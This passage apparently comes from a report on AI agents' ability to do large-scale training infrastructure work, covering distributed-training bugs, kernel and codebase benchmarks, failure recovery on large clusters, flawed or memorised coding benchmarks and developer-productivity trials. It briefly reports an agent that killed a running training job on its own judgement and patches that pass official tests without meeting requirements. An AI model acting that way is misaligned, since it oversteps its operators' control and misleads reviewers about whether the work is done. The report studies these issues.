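On one chip, both divisions are by one, so a single-chip test passes. On eight chips, nothing crashes, but with the simplest optimizer the model learns as if the step size were an eighth of the intended one, and an engineer might conclude that the settings were poor. The bug would be even harder to notice with Muon, because its updates don't depend on the overall size of the gradient. The mistake would then mainly affect things like the safeguard that shrinks unusually large gradients, which would rarely trigger.

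Experienced developers make such mistakes too. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced 11 known silent bugs from Nvidia's widely used training software and found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. Some bugs scaled an input wrongly, some sent data to the wrong group of chips, and some left out an all-reduce, so each chip continued with only part of a sum. In one case, tensor parallelism selected the wrong word representations, and the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct value by 3%.

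TTrace found that bug in 54 seconds by running one training step on several chips and on one, then comparing the intermediate results. Even correct results can differ in their last digits, because computers round numbers and several chips add them in a different order than one chip does. To estimate how large these differences should be, TTrace makes tiny changes to the input of the single-chip version and measures how much the results change. A much larger difference is probably a bug. The method needs a version of the model small enough for one chip, but it shows that a program can check at least some of this work quickly. Agents could run such checks, and developers could use them to score attempts in reinforcement learning.

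### Kernels that span several chips

A kernel is a short program that runs on the AI chip and does one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench*, published in June 2026, has 87 problems from codebases including Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Each starts with a working solution built from standard libraries. The model has to replace it with a kernel that moves data directly between the chips in a node.

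GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 28 problems (32%) on its first attempt, and 22 of its kernels were faster than the starting solution. With three attempts per problem, it solved 36 and beat the starting solution on 27. On its first attempts, it solved seven of the 12 problems in context parallelism, which splits long texts among chips, but only two of the 17 in tensor parallelism and three of the 11 in expert parallelism. For single chips, by contrast, *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that several specialised systems have written correct kernels for every problem in one level of the older KernelBench.

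Weaker models often wrote code that did not compile. Stronger models more often wrote kernels that ran but gave wrong results or deadlocked, with the chips waiting for each other forever. Together AI attributes this to poor reasoning about which chip holds which data and the order in which chips communicate, rather than to ignorance of the programming language.

Agents that can test their code do better than models that answer once. Gemini 3 Pro went from 24 correct solutions to 35 when it could compile, run and revise its kernels, although it stopped improving after about 20 rounds. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 101 communication tasks, run on hardware that included links between nodes. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 57.4% of the tasks, and for 30.7% of the tasks its code was also at least 95% as fast as an expert's version. Gemini 3.1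 Pro could make several attempts for about the same money, and reached 66.3% and 45.5%. But retries helped little on tasks that used specialised libraries. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the tasks for one such library even after five rounds, probably because it did not know how the library worked.

A few of the models' kernels were new and useful. One, for a step in Nvidia's reinforcement learning software, was up to 2.06 times as fast as the existing version, according to the conference abstract of *ParallelKernelBench*. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so the scores are probably too low for current agents. The tests also cover only part of the job, because an engineer has to fit a kernel into the software around it.

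### InfraDev

In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole changes to real software. They started with 21,389 changes that developers had merged into three public codebases since January 2025: Megatron-LM for training, vLLM for inference and verl for reinforcement learning. They kept those that changed at least 1,000 lines, came with new tests and were not later undone, then picked 36 that affected core functions. The average change covers 17.4 files and 1,818 lines, and 20 of the 36 need several chips to run. Nineteen add a feature, 15 reduce time, memory use or communication, one reorganises code and one fixes a bug.

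The agent receives the code as it was just before the change and a description of what the new version must do. It has 2.5 hours on a node with eight chips and must write its own tests. A task counts as resolved only if the agent's edits pass at least as many tests as the developers' version.

| Model | All 36 tasks | Training (19) | Inference (10) | Reinforcement learning (7) | Average share of tests passed |
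|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.9% | 52.6% | 10% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| HY4 preview | 36.1% | 42.1% | 10% | 57.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 42.1% | 10% | 28.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6% | 42.1% | 10% | 28.6% | 74.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.6% | 31.6% | 10% | 57.1% | 75.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 25.0% | 26.3% | 10% | 42.9% | 76.7% |

All six models passed most of the tests but resolved fewer than 40% of the tasks, so the typical patch mostly worked. Such a patch could save an engineer a lot of time if the remaining faults were easy to find, but the earlier gradient example shows that they may not be.

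The poor results on inference are consistent with OpenAI's, but ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-6 Sol resolved 14 of the 36 tasks and HY4 preview resolved 13, and a score of 14 is compatible with a true success rate of about 25% to 55%.

### Hidden probes

The developers' tests did not reliably show whether a patch worked. For 24 of the 36 changes, none of these tests checked a numerical result. Of the 15 changes meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 had no test for the saving, so a patch could pass without making the improvement at all.

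Deng and colleagues therefore had an agent write extra tests, called hidden probes. The agent first lists the requirements the change must meet. It then writes deliberately bad patches that violate a requirement but still pass the official tests, and writes probes to catch them. A probe is acceptable only if the developers' version passes it three times in a row and all the bad patches, the original code, and a hollow patch fail it. A hollow patch has the right function names but no working code behind them.

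During reinforcement learning, the training software repeatedly sends updated weights to the inference software. One change to verl reduces this communication by sending only the entries that differ from the previous step. In the probe's example, 655 entries have changed. One of the bad patches sends 65,536 but still passes the official tests, presumably because the right weights arrive in the end. It fails the probe, which counts the entries sent.

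The six models produced 216 patches for the 36 tasks. Of these, 102 passed all the official tests, but only 69 also passed the probes, a drop of 32%. The difference was greatest for verl, where GPT-6 Sol's score fell from seven out of seven on the official tests to three when the probes were included.

The probes call functions by name, so each task description has to include those names. Deng and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to give the required names and behaviour but not the method. When they used the developers' original descriptions for the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, neither of the two models they tried resolved any of them. This is weak evidence about skill, since a good patch with a differently named function would fail, but it shows how much the main results depend on exact specifications. Inside a company, somebody would have to write that specification, or the agent would have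 to work it out from the code and from colleagues.

### How the patches failed

Deng and colleagues sorted the failures of five models, leaving out GPT-6 Sol. Nearly half of the patches had structural errors, meaning the new code did not fit the surrounding program. Some crashed or called a function incorrectly, and others mishandled state, the data a program keeps between calls. State errors are easy to miss because a test of a single call may pass even when the second or third call goes wrong. Of the 35 patches with state errors, 15 passed the official tests and failed only on the probes.

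The groups overlap, because one patch can have several kinds of error. Behavioural errors appeared in 51 patches. In these, the code gives correct values but misses another requirement, such as using less memory. Many of these errors involved CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of operations on the chip and replay it without running the surrounding Python code. If that Python code was supposed to update something at every step, the update silently stops. On the four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60% of the patches had an error that appeared only in a particular mode, compared with 15% on the other tasks.

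Only 24 patches computed wrong numbers, all because of errors in the algorithm rather than a lack of numerical precision. One produced a loss of 19.95 when the correct value was zero. This surprised Deng and colleagues, who, as developers, usually find numerical precision harder to get right than the algorithm.

The agents wrote tests in 94 of the 103 runs the study examined, but fewer than 2% of the checks measured memory, time or communication. Of 11 runs that failed a probe for one of these, only one had included any check of that kind. The agents mostly checked that the code ran and gave the right answer, even when the purpose of the change was to make it more efficient.

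In response, Deng and colleagues wrote a skill file, a set of general instructions that the agent reads before it starts. In it, they ask the agent to find everything that uses a function it changes, check new calculations against a plain version on small inputs, and measure memory, time or traffic whenever the task is meant to reduce one of them. With the file, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Megatron-LM tasks rose from 42.1% to 52.6%.

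The gain is two more tasks out of 19, which could be luck. The instructions also came from studying failures on the same benchmark, so they may help less on other code. Still, if a page of advice can prevent some of the failures, part of the problem is careless testing rather than an inability to write the code. Developers could probably train their models to test more carefully.

Agents also struggle with infrastructure tasks that run on a single chip. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 85 such tasks, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 36.5%. The scoring is strict, because a performance task scores zero unless the agent beats the reference solution. If the reference is twice as fast as the original code, full marks require a fourfold speedup. But every model did worse on long tasks that involved a whole codebase than on single kernels. Together with the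 structural errors in InfraDev, this suggests that agents struggle at least as much with the size of the software as with the number of chips.

### What one attempt on one node leaves out

Each model made only one attempt at each InfraDev task. A company could run several agents and keep the best patch, if its tests were good enough to identify it. The time limit probably held back some models more than others. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 used about 137 of the 150 minutes on average, while GPT-6 Sol used 44. The study also didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, or GPT-6 Astra, which scores well above GPT-6 Sol on a chart-reading test reported on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. The best agents available might therefore do better than 38.9%.

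The score is too favourable as a guide to frontier companies because the code is public. Models may have seen these codebases, and even some of the changes, in training, and a company's private software would be less familiar. But the tasks are unusually large. Developers merged 1,918 changes into vLLM in June 2026 alone, and agents may do much better on the smaller ones.

No InfraDev task uses more than eight chips in one node. That is enough to expose a missing all-reduce or a gradient averaged twice, but not a problem caused by running on thousands of nodes. Ordinary code can become unusable on a large cluster even when no hardware fails. Foreman gives the example of loading PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, which involves looking up thousands of small files. This takes seconds on a laptop, but when 50,000 processes do it at once, they overwhelm the shared file system and delay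 the start of training by minutes. An agent that could test its code only on one node would not see this problem. Copying the files one by one to more than 256 nodes took one to two hours. Foreman instead packed the software into a single archive and had each node that received it pass it on to others, which reached 4,096 nodes in under 13 minutes.

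## Whether agents can keep a large training run healthy

A large run can fail even if all its software is correct. Over weeks on thousands of chips, hardware breaks, network connections drop and training can become unstable. Somebody has to notice each problem, find its cause and decide whether to stop the run.

In the November study, OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring, with a 79% success rate. But a monitoring task can be as simple as checking that a job is still making progress. Finding the cause of a problem and deciding whether to stop the run are separate skills.

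### What goes wrong

Each chip in a run has a worker, a process that carries out its share of the training. The workers exchange results at every step, so if one stops or slows down, it holds up all the others.

| Problem | What happens | What engineers see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or network fault | A chip, memory module or cable breaks | Usually a crash with an error message |
| Stalled worker | One worker never joins an exchange, and the rest wait for it | No progress and no new log entries |
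| Straggler | A chip still works, but slowly | Every step takes longer |
| Silent data corruption | A faulty chip gives wrong results without an error | A sudden jump in the loss, an invalid number or nothing at all |
| Loss spike | Training becomes unstable | The loss jumps, then recovers or stays high |
| Numerical drift | Rounding errors or lost updates build up | Often a normal loss curve |
| Data bug | The model trains on the wrong text or targets | Often a normal loss curve |

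Slow machines, called stragglers, often delay large training jobs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training with 504 GPUs, cites a study of very large clusters in which stragglers affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed those jobs by 35% on average.

Numerical and data problems can last much longer because the loss may keep falling. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several that Amazon found while checking training software for new models. In one, the software stored weights at low precision, and 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values. In another, the software left the token that ends a reply out of the training targets, so training never taught the model when to stop.

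Testing the model alone would miss most silent training errors. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 18 known cases and found that a test of the model could catch only three. Most of the other errors were in the surrounding software, such as the code for distributed training or data loading.

### Llama 3's 419 failures

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest Llama 3 model (405 billion weights), is still one of the most detailed public records of failures in a large run. The run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and 13% to software bugs. Six were cases of silent data corruption.

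The average time between unexpected failures was

$$\frac{54 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{419} \approx 3.1 \text{ hours}$$

The cluster had 2,048 nodes of eight chips. At the same rate per chip, a single node would fail once every

$$\frac{54 \text{ days}}{419} \times 2{,}048 \approx 264 \text{ days}$$

An eight-hour task on one node would therefore encounter a failure about once in 800 attempts. Even if all 71 of METR's expert attempts at RE-Bench had used a full node, the chance of any failure among them would have been less than one in ten. Small benchmarks almost never test this skill unless their designers add faults on purpose.

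Failure rates vary a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job, or one failure every 42 days per node. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, or roughly once every 14 months per node. Even at the higher of these rates, an eight-hour task on one node would meet a failure only once in about 126 attempts.

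Meta reports that Llama 3's training run needed significant manual intervention only three times, and that automation handled the other failures. Despite the failures, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Agents can use this automation as people do, so they would be most useful in the few cases it can't handle.

### From a failed chip to a restart

Suppose that a chip fails 15 minutes after the run last saved a checkpoint. Recovery has four steps:

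1. Detection. If the failure produces an error message, monitoring software can notice it in about a minute. A stalled worker may produce no message until a time limit of 30 or 60 minutes runs out.
2. Isolation. The software or an engineer identifies the faulty node and removes it from the job. The LLM360 K2 team kept four spare nodes ready as replacements.
3. Rollback. All the workers load the last checkpoint, because the work done since then is lost.
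4. Restart. Training resumes and repeats the lost 15 minutes.

If isolation takes ten minutes and reloading takes five, the run loses 31 minutes in total. On 16,384 chips, that is about 8,500 chip-hours, enough compute for more than 130 full RE-Bench attempts. To keep more than 90% of its training time useful, Meta could lose at most about 19 minutes per unexpected failure.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the amount of repeated work, but saving them also takes time. If $C$ is the time to save a checkpoint, $M$ the average time between failures and $\tau$ the time between checkpoints, the share of time lost is roughly

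$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest at

$$\tau = \sqrt{2CM}$$

Engineers call this the Young-Daly formula. With 186 minutes between failures, as in the Llama 3 run, and a one-minute pause for each save, the best interval is $\sqrt{2 \times 1 \times 186} \approx 19$ minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take up about 5% of the time. If a save takes only ten seconds, the best interval falls to about eight minutes and the total time lost to about 4%. On a single node that fails every 264 days, with one-minute saves, the best interval would be over 14 hours.

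### ByteDance's record

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger and newer record, with about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 72% of the incidents had clear signs such as an error message, and 11% were harder to detect, nearly all of them stalled jobs. In the other 17%, staff stopped a job to change code or data. The jobs varied in size, so these figures don't give a failure rate for a single large run.

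The same symptom can have different causes. In jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues examined 62 errors in which a program tried to use memory it should not have. They traced 41 to the researchers' code and 21 to the hardware or underlying software, which also caused 21 of 26 stalls. In another company's clusters, however, *CCL-D* (2026) found that 59% of stalls happened because chips attempted mismatched exchanges and 29% because of hardware faults. An agent that learned the usual causes at one company could therefore misdiagnose stalls at another.

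ByteDance's ByteRobust system tries to isolate a fault quickly, even if it cannot find the exact cause. When a job stalls, it compares which line of code each worker has reached. If it can narrow the problem down only to a group of machines, it removes the whole group. It can also go back to an earlier version of the code, in case a recent change caused the failure. Spare machines run self-tests in advance, and ByteRobust stores backup copies of each checkpoint on machines that are unlikely to fail together. As a result, it can save after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead, whereas others often save every 30 minutes. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

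Some faults still took people hours to find. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify machines that were silently corrupting data, partly because the error was intermittent and appeared only with certain types of data.

Conventional software is also fast at finding slow or stalled machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a Meta tool that analyses communication records from more than 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs in which training steps slowed from four seconds to over 200 seconds. The monitoring system found the slow workers by comparing workers that should have taken equally long, and normal speed returned after the affected nodes left the job. A language model would add little to these comparisons, but it could be more useful when the cause lies in unfamiliar code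 or when several explanations fit the measurements.

### Forty restarts from one checkpoint

Loss spikes call for more judgement than a broken chip, because there may be no part to replace. Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct divergence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a much less stable run. The team's largest model has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. During pretraining, the team rolled back to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times, and 35 of those times followed a loss spike.

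Every half hour, a simple program checked for loss spikes, which it identified as ten steps in a row with a loss above 0.97 and a peak above 1.2. If it found one, it restarted training from the last checkpoint before the spike. This worked for many spikes, but near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and restarting from step 199,500 led to more spikes at nearly the same place. The run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. Spikes later returned, and the run restarted more than 40 times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem.

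The K2 Team left the program without a limit on restarts so that an engineer would see repeated failures and choose a deeper rollback. Going back 3,500 steps meant repeating about 117 billion tokens of training, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations at the usual estimate of six per active weight per token. That is as much compute as about 180 RE-Bench attempts. A person or agent that noticed the pattern after five restarts instead of 40 could save a lot of time, but one that rolled back too readily would repeat good work.

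Earlier warning would help, but the usual measurements gave little of it. Gradient size, a common sign of instability, was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, and the K2 Team suspects that its rise may already be part of the spike.

### What agents have diagnosed

Companies already use agents to find the causes of failures. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. Research on such agents goes back at least to Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2024), who built one for AI clusters, along with a benchmark.

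At Meta, agents help debug training jobs that stall until a communication exchange exceeds its time limit. Liu, Wu and Thakore explain in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (2026) that the error appears where the job gets stuck, which may be far from the original mistake, and that finding that mistake can take people days or weeks. The agent groups the workers by the last exchange each one reached, works backwards to the first point where they differed, and reads the code there.

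In an illustrative example from Liu and colleagues, most workers are waiting at exchange 812, a few are still at 811, and one has left the training step early. The agent finds a stopping rule that depends on each worker's own data, so one worker can stop while the others continue. The fix is for all workers to make the same decision. Liu and colleagues find the approach useful but give no success rate, and people still confirm the cause and fix the code.

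*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes five diagnoses by coding agents at the chip maker AMD. In one, training on 192 GPUs had become 23% slower without an error. The agent found network problems on four nodes, and a new job that excluded them ran 30% faster than the slowed one. In another, the system reported that two workers had crashed. The agent noticed that one of them had later logged its own supposed crash, and power readings showed that both had been working normally. All five cases were successes that Huang and Gu chose to present, and several needed repeated analysis and correction.

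Wen and colleagues give more systematic figures from Amazon. A coding agent checked 13 combinations of models and training software and found 61 problems, 32 of which gave no obvious sign during training. At least 16 of those 32 were in runs that had passed Amazon's tests for stable training. The agent traced 50 of the 61 problems to the responsible code. However, a person approved its plans and confirmed every finding, and the figures don't show how many problems it missed.

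One of these problems is also good evidence that small tasks are a useful guide. A job on eight nodes had run out of memory, and the agent reproduced the error on a single node in about three minutes. It then found the operation responsible by reading the code and running a small test on an ordinary processor. If agents can often reproduce large failures at a smaller scale, part of the work of maintaining a run resembles a benchmark research task. But Amazon's recommended setups used at most 16 nodes, and faults that appear only on thousands of chips may be harder to reproduce on a few.

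### What the benchmarks measure

The closest public benchmarks mostly test diagnosis in other kinds of system. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on faults in live cloud services and scores separately whether they identify the cause and whether they restore the service. The testers ran it with and without injected noise. In the better of these two conditions, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in 61.5% of attempts, restored the service in 78.5% and did both in 54.8%. In the other condition, it did both in 39.6%. Stronger models have come out since. Agents can sometimes repair a service without understanding the fault, much as a training team can remove a suspect machine without knowing what is wrong with it.

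*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the code that caused real failures in large distributed systems. The agents often identified a relevant component but not the lines responsible. Training software is also a distributed system, but its workers have to synchronize much more closely than most cloud services do.

Researchers have tested methods for detecting training faults in small programs. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) tests statistical classifiers using 5,542 training records from 38 programs with deliberately inserted faults. These classifiers can learn to recognise a particular program rather than the fault, and some of the gains from extra measurements disappeared on programs they had not seen. Language-model agents may generalise better, but a fair test would still need runs they had never encountered.

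No public benchmark puts an agent in charge of a live training run on thousands of chips. There is also no public test of whether an agent makes good decisions about stopping such a run.

### Deciding whether to stop

Noticing faults and deciding to stop need separate tests. Suppose an alarm goes off on a cluster of 32,000 chips, and investigating it means stopping the run for an hour. If the fault is real and the run continues, it will spoil a full day of training. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is more than one in 24, or about 4%.

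Llama 3's training run had a known case of silent data corruption about once every nine days. A monitor that checked for it every half hour would make 432 checks for each real case. If it caught every case but gave a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks, about one alarm in five would be real, and stopping the run at each alarm would be right. If it gave a false alarm on 10% of healthy checks, only one alarm in 44 would be real, and stopping each time would waste more than it saved. Yet on a benchmark with equal numbers of healthy and faulty runs, a monitor with that 10% false alarm rate would score 95%.

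The little evidence on agents' decisions comes from much smaller runs. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a collection of language-model research tasks, describes an agent that had about 21 hours left and a training job that needed about ten. The agent killed the job to look for a more efficient method and ended up with a worse result. This is a single case from an older model.

Newer systems give agents more control. In *AutoRL* (2026), four agents watch different aspects of a reinforcement learning run, and others can change the run while it is under way. Companies are more cautious with large runs. AMD's recommended setup lets the agent read logs and measurements but not start or cancel jobs, so that the agent's mistakes cannot affect a run. According to Fortune, OpenAI also has people decide whether to pause a system.

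The K2 Team has published its training logs and many intermediate checkpoints, which could be used to build a first public test. An evaluator could show an agent the logs up to a spike and ask whether to continue, restart or roll back, and how far. The logs would show how the engineers' choices turned out. But to score any other choice properly, the evaluator would have to use a large cluster to resume training from that point.

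## How agents perform in large, mature codebases

Engineers at a frontier company rarely write a program from scratch. The software that trains, serves and tests the models has grown over years, and most changes affect code that other teams wrote and still use. In InfraDev, nearly half of the failed patches did not fit the surrounding code. Researchers have studied this problem for longer in ordinary software, where there is far more data.

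### What old code demands

Suppose an agent has to speed up a function that loads examples from a dataset. It first has to find the function and everything that depends on it. At about ten tokens a line, a codebase with a million lines is ten million tokens long, so the agent has to search the code instead of reading all of it.

The agent then writes a faster version that returns the same examples in a different order. Training still works, but another team's evaluation program matches examples to stored answers by position, so it now reports wrong scores without any error message. An old function may have hundreds of callers (pieces of code that use it) in distant parts of the codebase.

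An agent's change to a mature codebase can work correctly and still be bad. The agent may have ignored the company's standard way of reading files, perhaps because nobody wrote it down and only colleagues know it. It may also have used a clever trick that saves a few seconds but could add hours of work when somebody has to change the function again in a year or two.

Open-source projects do this kind of work in public. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a project maintainer reviews it. The maintainer either merges the change into the official code or asks for revisions. Most tests of agents in large codebases use these records.

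### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known test of this kind is SWE-bench, from 2023, which used resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent received the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and had to write a fix that passed two sets of hidden tests. The first set had failed on the old code. The second had passed on the old code and was included to reveal some kinds of damage to other parts of the program.

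Many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then widely used this benchmark to report progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

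The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests used a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a correct fix failed if it named the function differently. In another, the tests covered three bugs that the original developers had fixed together, but the agent's instructions described only one.

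That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 were all sound. Epoch AI had put the share at 5% to 10%, and its page on *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room to measure further improvement.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its fix word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Old scores are hard to correct because unfair tests lower them and memorized answers raise them.

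### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests, built it from the histories of public and private projects and made the tasks longer and more realistic. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part has 731 tasks and adds Go, TypeScript and JavaScript to Python. The agent again has to make new tests pass without breaking existing functions.

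The replacement benchmark did not last long either, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of it. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks judged 249 broken.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% means the model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For the others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the codebase.

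In both benchmarks, the issues and tests came from people who were working together, often after long discussions, and who wrote the tests to check one particular change. The tests are therefore a poor way to judge a different solution to the same problem, and they don't measure code quality.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. To account for differences in maintainers' taste, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

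Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the benchmark. Some patches did not fix the problem, and others broke something elsewhere. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

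The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. But it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, and the original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. None of the models is newer than autumn 2025.

METR found some sign that the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance was growing, with acceptance rising 9.6 points a year more slowly. But most of that difference disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

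### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's written rules on tests and style, but must work out the unwritten ones from the code.

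Each maintainer lists the faults that would make them refuse a change, called blockers, and less serious points of quality. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the points it satisfies. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and further checks cover things that such tests miss:

- The agent's own tests have to fail on the old code. If they pass, they don't detect the problem.
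- The change must stay within limits on its size and on which files it touches.
- A language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which prevents failures like the one over `get_annotation`.
- A language model also judges style and design against the maintainer's instructions.

One task requires the program to send every warning through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8's code sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made bypassing the function a blocker, so the solution scored zero even though it worked.

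Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the codebases are 25% larger. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that the agent could infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix it in both places.

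On the new version, the eight models listed scored between 17.7% (Kimi K3) and 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5), with GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. That is a spread of 28 points, while the same models were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1. Weaker models apparently lose more points when they have to work out what the maintainer wants. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

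The 49.1% score means that at least 49.1% of the attempts had no blockers, because solutions with a blocker score zero and all others score at most 100%. The true share is probably higher, so maintainers would probably refuse fewer than 51% of the model's changes. These were also first attempts, made without reviewer comments. A model that produces mergeable changes half the time from a short description could save a maintainer a lot of work, but someone still has to check which changes are mergeable.

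Outsiders cannot check much of this because Cognition, which also sells coding agents, keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". The projects are public, so models may know their code, but in 80% of the new tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Remembering the merged change therefore helps less than it does in SWE-bench Verified.

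### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR timed 16 experienced developers at work to measure how useful AI was to them, and published the results as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had contributed for about five years to projects averaging more than a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that typically took about two hours. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

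The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so the slowdown was hard to predict from benchmark scores.

The setting was hard for AI because the developers were already fast and knew their code extremely well, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere the AI could read it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting them. The trial is good evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts on their own code, but it did not measure AI's effect on programmers in general.

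### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give the results but regard them as unreliable:

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
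| Ten who returned | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One told METR (2026) that they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

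A trial could understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, so it saves 40% of the total time. If the developer keeps four of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 52 hours with AI instead of 60, and the measured saving is only 13%.

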